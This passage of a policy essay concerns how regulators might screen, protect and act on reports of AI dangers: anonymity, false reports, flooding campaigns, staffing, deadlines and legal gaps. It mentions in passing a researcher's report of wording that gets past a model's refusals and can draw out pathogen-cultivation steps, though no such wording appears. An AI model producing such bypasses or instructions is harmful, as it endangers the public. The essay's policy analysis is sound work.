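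None of these conversations was a report to a regulator, so the tests cannot show whether neglected users stop reporting. Toxicity is also a poor measure of the dangers that matter most here, because a polite conversation in which a model explains how to cultivate a pathogen might get a very low toxicity score.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation gives the regulator the amount of damage each risk could do as soon as the report arrives. Real staff have to find this out, which may be the hardest part of their work. If they guess from the sender's job title, they will favour experts even when an ordinary user has found a more serious risk.

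The researchers also chose settings that favour experts. The scale for expert damage in the paper's supplement is half the one in its main text, and using it would halve the gap between experts and communities. More importantly, the researchers set the probability that communities report security risks to zero. Yet the flood of malicious packages at RubyGems was a security incident, and the people who first saw it ran a code library.

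Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that their model is a simplification and call for data from real regulators. The model is most useful as a warning that a sensible-looking rule for choosing reports may discourage the people whose reports it neglects, but it cannot be used to estimate the size of that effect. It also contains no false reports, so it does not test the concern that junk reports will crowd out serious ones.

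### Screening 10,000 reports

Suppose an office receives 10,000 reports in a year, of which 50 are serious. Staff spend ten minutes on each report and pass on 90 per cent of the serious ones and 5 per cent of the rest. That leaves 45 serious reports among about 540. Triage has raised the share of serious reports from one in 200 to about one in 12, but most investigations will still find nothing serious.

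The office could add a second check, in which a specialist spends two hours on each remaining report and passes on 90 per cent of the serious ones and 10 per cent of the others. Or it could accept only reports that come with evidence, such as a transcript or a document. Suppose that 80 per cent of the people with serious reports can supply evidence, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. If a full investigation takes 16 hours, the results are:

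| Method | Reports investigated | Serious reports among them | Staff hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | About 540 | 45 | 10,300 |
| Two screens | About 90 | About 40 | 4,200 |
| Evidence required, then one screen | About 135 | 36 | 2,500 |

These percentages are all invented, but they illustrate a real trade-off. The second check saves more than half the work and loses about five serious reports. Requiring evidence saves even more work but loses nine, and these may include some of the most important. The contractor in case B might have to break a confidentiality agreement to attach the missing test results, and the electrician in case C may have only a memory of the building. It would be better to accept a description of where the evidence is, and to read reports with attached evidence sooner.

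The right check also depends on the danger. An anonymous message saying that thieves are copying a model's weights may be very doubtful, but calling the developer takes only a few minutes. Staff can test the wording in case A by entering it into the model and counting the failures, while checking case C could require a visit.

The office would not know which serious reports it had rejected, and checking a random sample of the rejects would probably not reveal them. The first screen leaves five serious reports among about 9,460 rejects, so a sample of 500 has only about a one in four chance of including any of them. The office could learn more by having someone submit realistic test reports and counting how many pass the screen.

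Staff are less likely to miss a real danger when several people report it. If staff wrongly reject each report 10 per cent of the time, independently, they will reject all three reports of the same danger only once in a thousand times. But *High-Quality Chaos* describes a new kind of duplicate, in which people using AI send remarkably detailed reports of the same flaw. Three people who relied on the same tool may just be repeating its error, so staff should not treat their reports as independent.

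### Anonymous reports

Rotblat would have disregarded every anonymous report and acted on others only after checking that the reporter was acting in good faith. A person who gives a name can answer questions and has a reputation to lose. Ganz and Koch take the opposite view, writing in their guide to AI whistleblowing law that authorities must provide a way to report anonymously. Someone who could lose a job or a visa may not trust any office to keep their name secret.

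Rotblat's rule is too strict for AI, because staff can check some reports without knowing who sent them. In case A, for example, they can test whether the wording defeats the model's refusals. Judging the reporter's good faith first also risks repeating the SEC's mistake with Harry Markopolos.

Anonymity is a bigger problem in case B, where investigators would want to know what the tests measured and when the firm delivered the results. A two-way anonymous channel is a good compromise. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* provides one, but only for people with a professional connection to AI providers.

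Everyone else files Article 85 complaints through the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and contact details. Requiring names is a reasonable way to limit junk complaints from a very large public, but it leaves out independent researchers who fear a lawsuit, even if their evidence is easy to check.

Elsewhere, anonymous reporters have fewer guarantees. The EU's whistleblower directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, lets member states decide whether recipients must follow up anonymous reports. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not require anonymity for reports to California's attorney general or emergency office.

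A secure inbox can't protect someone whose information identifies them. If only four people knew about the missing results in case B, demanding those particular tests would lead the developer to those four. Investigators could hide the source by asking several firms for all their test results, though they would have more to read.

### Penalties for false reports

Rotblat also suggested penalties for deliberately false information. These might deter hoaxers who give their real names and live within reach of the law. They would do little to deter anonymous or foreign hoaxers, and they could frighten honest people who know they may be wrong. In the screening example, if fear of prosecution kept away one in ten serious reporters, the system would lose five serious reports, as many as it loses at the first screen.

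A law can reduce this fear by punishing only people who knew their report was false, and by making the prosecutor prove they knew. It should also protect people who make honest mistakes. Ganz and Koch recommend a reasonable belief standard, which protects a report if a reasonable person with similar expertise, in the same circumstances, would have believed it. An electrician would therefore be held to a lower standard than an AI engineer.

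A milder response is to put people who repeatedly file false reports at the back of the queue. This works only while they keep using the same name, as curl's unsuccessful bans show.

### Campaigns by rivals and states

Some people will send false reports to make the system fail. Rotblat warned that a government planning to break a treaty might flood the reporting system to discredit it. AI makes this much easier, because software can write thousands of plausible reports that all look different. If an attacker added 90,000 false reports to the 10,000 in the screening example, the first screen would pass on about 5,000 in total, and fewer than one in 100 of those would be serious.

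If someone deliberately floods the office with reports, staff can limit the damage by grouping similar reports and investigating a few from each group before reading the others. They can also keep a separate queue for people whose earlier reports were accurate. That queue would protect part of the office's time, but first-time reporters would wait longer during a flood.

Reports from rival companies are a different problem, because a competitor may be both hostile and correct. Markopolos, for example, worked for a competitor of Madoff. Ganz and Koch would protect a disclosure whatever the reporter's motive. This is sensible because a misleading safety report is just as misleading if the person who exposes it hopes to win the developer's customers. A hostile motive is still a good reason to check the evidence before accusing anyone in public, since news of an investigation could badly damage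 an innocent company. Rotblat said that when and how to confront an accused government with the evidence needed more study, and the same is true for AI developers.

### A culture of denunciation

Rotblat accepted that reporting carries the stigma of spying on colleagues and fellow citizens, but he believed the stigma would go once national and international law approved of reporting. History gives reason to doubt this. Historians have found that many people in Nazi Germany, with the state's approval, denounced neighbours to the Gestapo to settle private quarrels.

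Reporting an AI developer is less dangerous in this respect, because the target is usually a company with lawyers, and the main power of whoever receives the report is to fine it. The danger would grow under a treaty like the one MIRI's researchers drafted, which would limit unmonitored chips for individuals too. Neighbours and former friends could then report individuals, who would be much less able to defend themselves than a company.

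A recipient can reduce the danger by accepting reports only about what models and organisations do, and by deleting material about people's opinions or private lives. This would rule out much of the register of scientists' movements that Rotblat wanted. The recipient would lose some useful clues, but people are more likely to accept a reporting scheme that does not keep files on them.

### Dangerous details

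The researcher in case A has to share the wording that gets past the model's refusals, or nobody can check the claim. The report may also include the model's instructions for cultivating a pathogen. An office that collected hundreds of such reports would be an attractive target for thieves, and any employee who read them could leak or misuse them.

The European Union's directive requires recipients to keep the information in a report from unauthorised staff. The AI Office has promised certified encryption and restricted internal access, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. These measures mainly protect whistleblowers, but they can also limit the spread of dangerous information.

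A stricter system would divide each report into two parts. Triage staff would read a summary giving the model's name, the kind of danger and how often the method worked. A few specialists could open a sealed part containing the method's wording, and the system would record who opened it. The form would include an instruction to leave out the model's dangerous answers, since specialists could reproduce them if necessary.

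This would make triage less accurate, because staff would have to judge a report without seeing its best evidence. Urgent cases might also wait for one of the few people with permission to open them. The alternative is to let everyone in the office read everything, which is hard to defend when a report concerns a biological weapon.

Secrecy may not last long. Stenberg points out that attackers can find software flaws with the same AI tools that honest researchers use, and others could presumably rediscover a way past a model's safeguards too. The office therefore has to get the flaw fixed while it is still secret.

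### Expertise and power

Staff need technical knowledge to recognise a serious report and legal powers to act on it. Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives AI reports to have AI expertise or ready access to it. The SEC gives some idea of the staff a large reporting scheme needs. In September 2024 its whistleblower office had about 30 people, including 18 attorneys. They spent much of their time on claims for rewards and returned more than 3,000 calls from the public that year. Other staff investigated the tips.

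LawAI argues that California's emergency office, Cal OES, and its attorney general both need specialised expertise and should work closely together. Developers' incident reports go to Cal OES, while employees' warnings about catastrophic risks may go to the attorney general. One office could therefore receive a warning and the other a report of the incident that followed, without either connecting the two.

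In case B, the developer holds most of the evidence, so someone who suspects that a safety report omits bad results needs both expertise and the power to demand the original results. The AI Office and California's attorney general have such powers, but Cal OES doesn't. LawAI adds that Cal OES "lacks clear powers to compel companies to change their behavior". It could therefore receive an accurate report from a member of the public and still be unable to make the developer fix the problem.

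### Deadlines and published results

The EU directive lets authorities take six months instead of three to respond if they have good reason, and skip the seven-day acknowledgement if the reporter objects or if it might reveal their identity. For reports made through its own tool, the AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 working days whether it has authority over the case, according to eucrim. Someone who has written to the wrong office can therefore soon try another.

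SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state has no deadline for reading reports from the public.

Ganz and Koch say that potential whistleblowers stay silent mainly because they believe nothing will happen, and that deadlines help to overcome this belief. Their guide offers no evidence for this, though the claim fits the assumption behind the simulation. A prompt reply might keep people reporting even when the office decides not to investigate. But if staff have to answer thousands of people on time, they may send a standard letter with no useful information.

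A deadline for replying to a report also doesn't require the authority to act by that date. RubyGems suspended sign-ups in May 2026, and the main attack on Hugging Face came two months later. An authority that received a report from RubyGems in May and took the full three months to respond would have met its deadline in August, after the attack.

Published results would let outsiders judge whether an office acts on the reports it receives. Ganz and Koch recommend regularly publishing anonymised figures on how many cases arrive, how they end and how long they take. Separate figures for reports from insiders, third-party workers and outsiders would also help, since the total could hide the neglect of community reports that Cebrian and colleagues warn about. The office would have to combine small groups so that the figures did not identify anyone.

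The SEC's report for fiscal 2025 breaks tips down by subject, with market manipulation accounting for 28 per cent and fraudulent offerings for 27 per cent. The people who sent the tips chose these categories, so the figures show what they suspected rather than what investigators found.

### Dangers that break no law

Even a recipient with excellent staff and strong powers may be unable to act on a report if nobody has broken a law. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A covered employee's warning about a danger that breaks no law may therefore lead to no action, even though the law protects the employee who gives it.

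The recipient could ask the developer to make changes, warn other companies whose models may have the same flaw, or tell legislators that the law has a gap. NASA's aviation scheme works roughly this way, but airlines have strong reasons to heed its alerts, because they can lose passengers and money after a crash. An AI developer may have less reason to act if the danger has not yet harmed anyone and fixing it would delay a product.
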